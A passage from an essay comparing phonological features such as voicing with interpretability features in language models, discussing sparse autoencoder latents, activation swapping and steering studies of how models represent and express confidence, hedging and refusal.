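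Choi and colleagues had a stronger check for their speech networks. They computed directions from phonological labels but tested eight of them with acoustic measurements. All eight changed the sound as phonetics predicts. But the researchers concede that they cannot tell whether a direction depends on the label picking out a natural class or only on a consistent phonetic difference.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, but a researcher reintroduces a label by searching thousands of latents for one that fits a name.

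Phonetics also relies on labels. Lisker and Abramson had to sort their recordings into /b/ and /p/ before they could report an average VOT for each. But another researcher can sort the same measurements by a different label, such as [spread glottis], whereas a direction computed from one label has to be recomputed for another.

### A few dozen features and millions of names

*The Sound Pattern of English* has one of the most phonetically detailed feature systems, and Odden counts at least 26 defined features in it. The sparse autoencoders that Grindrod discusses have between 4,096 and 34 million features.

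Mayer and Daland point out that languages tend to use the same contrast repeatedly. If a language distinguishes /b/ from /p/ and /d/ from /t/, we have some reason to expect it to distinguish /g/ from /k/. A latent named "references to air conditioning systems" supports no comparable prediction about what other latents the network has.

An open-ended list also makes names harder to refute. If "sycophancy" covers two mechanisms, researchers can replace it with two narrower names, and then split those. Each split may be justified, but researchers who can always add another name will eventually find names that fit. A phonologist who replaces [voice] with [spread glottis] has to show that the new label also works for the language's other sounds.

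Most phonological features have two values, while a latent can be active to any degree. Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the strength of "royal" in a model's representation of *king*. A direction's effects can also change with its strength, as steering towards anger showed, so a test for equal effects has to cover the strengths that people plan to use.

This last difference is smaller than it looks, because speakers also realise [voice] to varying degrees. Choi and colleagues connect the gradual effects of their voicing direction to phonological theories in which features can have more than two values.

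### Reading and setting internal states

Kingston and colleagues had to infer what their listeners perceived, and they could not hold a perceived quality fixed while changing the sound. Researchers with access to a network's weights can read and set its activations. The long disagreement about voicing is therefore a poor reason to expect an equally long one about networks.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this access to study how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in answers to trivia questions. They took the model's internal state at the line break after one answer and put it in the same place after another, which nobody can do with a listener's impressions of two syllables. The model's confidence rating fell when they replaced the state from a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, and rose when they did the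 reverse. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no such shift, so the state carried information about confidence and not only about the answer.

The researchers also disrupted the model's access to its answer, which reduced its confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the state at the line break recovered only part of the original confidence. They acknowledge that this state may be one of several overlapping mechanisms.

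Access to the network can also help researchers correct mistakes they make from observation alone. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks latents by how they vary with the model's output put one latent first, but switching it off barely changed this probability. Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

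Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they found the same problem across four pairs of models and SAEs. Linear probes correctly predicted whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the output in only 17 to 35% of cases. This is worse than chance, partly because the probes read only the last position and predict no change if the latent is active only earlier. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, gave the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases. Guo and colleagues also prove that observing a network cannot, in general, show how it would respond to such interventions, because two networks could agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to a change that none of those prompts produces.

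Researchers can control the numbers exactly and still be wrong about what they represent, as the false features in earlier swapping experiments show. Also, only people who have the weights have this control.

### "Expresses uncertainty"

Suppose researchers find a direction in a chatbot and name it "expresses uncertainty". It is active when the model uses hedging words such as *perhaps*, gives its answer a low probability, or refuses to guess. This looks much like voicing, because one label covers three forms. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations generally examined such behaviours separately, but a few experiments now compare them.

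The name has an independent check of a kind, because researchers can ask the model the same question repeatedly. Ji and colleagues group the answers by meaning and calculate their entropy:

−Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all name Paris, the entropy is 0. If five name Paris and five name Lyon, it is 0.69. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and expressed doubt was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on a third. The direction's name may therefore describe the model's answers well, but nobody should shorten it to "is uncertain".

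#### Twenty features and three kinds of answer

Hedges, stated probabilities and refusals are all outputs, so we need to know whether they come from the same internal state. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this in the small model Qwen3-4B. They gave it stories in which an object, such as a pencil, is in one of three boxes. The model can be certain where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, but should express uncertainty if it rules out only one.

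They selected 20 transcoder features that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards *might* or *could* instead of *is* or *did*. Suppressing these features in stories where the model had hedged correctly reduced its success from 99% to 0%. The researchers then tripled the features' strength in stories where the model had been overconfident:

| How the model had to express uncertainty | Overconfident answers | Corrected by strengthening the features |
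|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score below 5 out of 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same features clearly affect both hedging and refusal, but they hardly change the scores. Mazzaccara and colleagues explain that the model already gave too much probability to a score of 5, an average of 0.95 in these errors. The expected score did fall slightly.

That is probably not the full explanation. For hedging words, strengthening the features raised the probability of an uncertain answer from 0.11 to 0.95, a shift of about 5 in log-odds. The same shift would have raised the probability of a score below 5 from 0.05 to about 0.89. Averages convert only roughly into log-odds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these features affect scores much less. This would make sense, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on particular words. Other features,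 closer to how the model assesses the story, might affect all three kinds of answer.

#### Two reasons to refuse

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an assessment by asking four models multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured the probability each model gave its chosen answer and, separately, the confidence it stated in words. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict refusals even after accounting for the other.

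In Gemma 3 27B, the internal state just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in the first measure and 39% in the second. The researchers conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal state. But a state with thousands of dimensions can contain several variables, so it can account for variation in both measures even if they don't share a single cause.

Refusal also depends on how much confidence the model requires before it answers. The researchers describe the probability of refusing as

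σ((*T* − *C*)/τ)

where *C* is the model's confidence, *T* is the required threshold, τ sets how gradual the change is, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose *C* is 60 and τ is 10. With a threshold of 50, the model refuses 27% of the time. With a threshold of 80, it refuses 88% of the time, although its confidence has not changed. A refusal can therefore come from low confidence or from a strict threshold, much as a German /b/ may have vibration because the speaker aims for it or because nothing stops it.

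Steering Gemma from low to high confidence reduced refusals from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that the steering direction affects refusal, but it is less certain that "confidence" is the right name for it. The researchers chose examples for computing the direction by subtracting the probability of refusing from the probability of the best answer, so their measure of confidence already included refusal. They also estimate that about a quarter of the steering effect came from a change in the decision rule.

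#### What would keep the three forms together?

Further training could also separate the three forms. A company might train its chatbot to use fewer hedging words because users find them irritating, without training it to refuse less often or state higher probabilities. A monitor that relied on the old link between hedging and refusal could then fail.

The three forms also lack an obvious common scale. Ji and colleagues define expressed doubt as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. This works for "maybe Bournemouth" and "Bournemouth, 60%", but less well for "I don't know", which makes no claim for the listener to believe.

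Access to internal states makes a more decisive experiment possible. Researchers could record the candidate variable while the model reads a story that rules out two boxes, then hold it at that value while the model reads a story that rules out only one. If the model now answers confidently in words, reports a high score and no longer refuses, the variable probably controls all three. If the wording and refusals change but the score stays low, the missing evidence affects the score through something other than this variable. Until someone does this experiment, a developer who strengthens "expresses uncertainty" to make a chatbot more careful should separately check the probabilities it reports, because they may not change even if it hedges and refuses more often.
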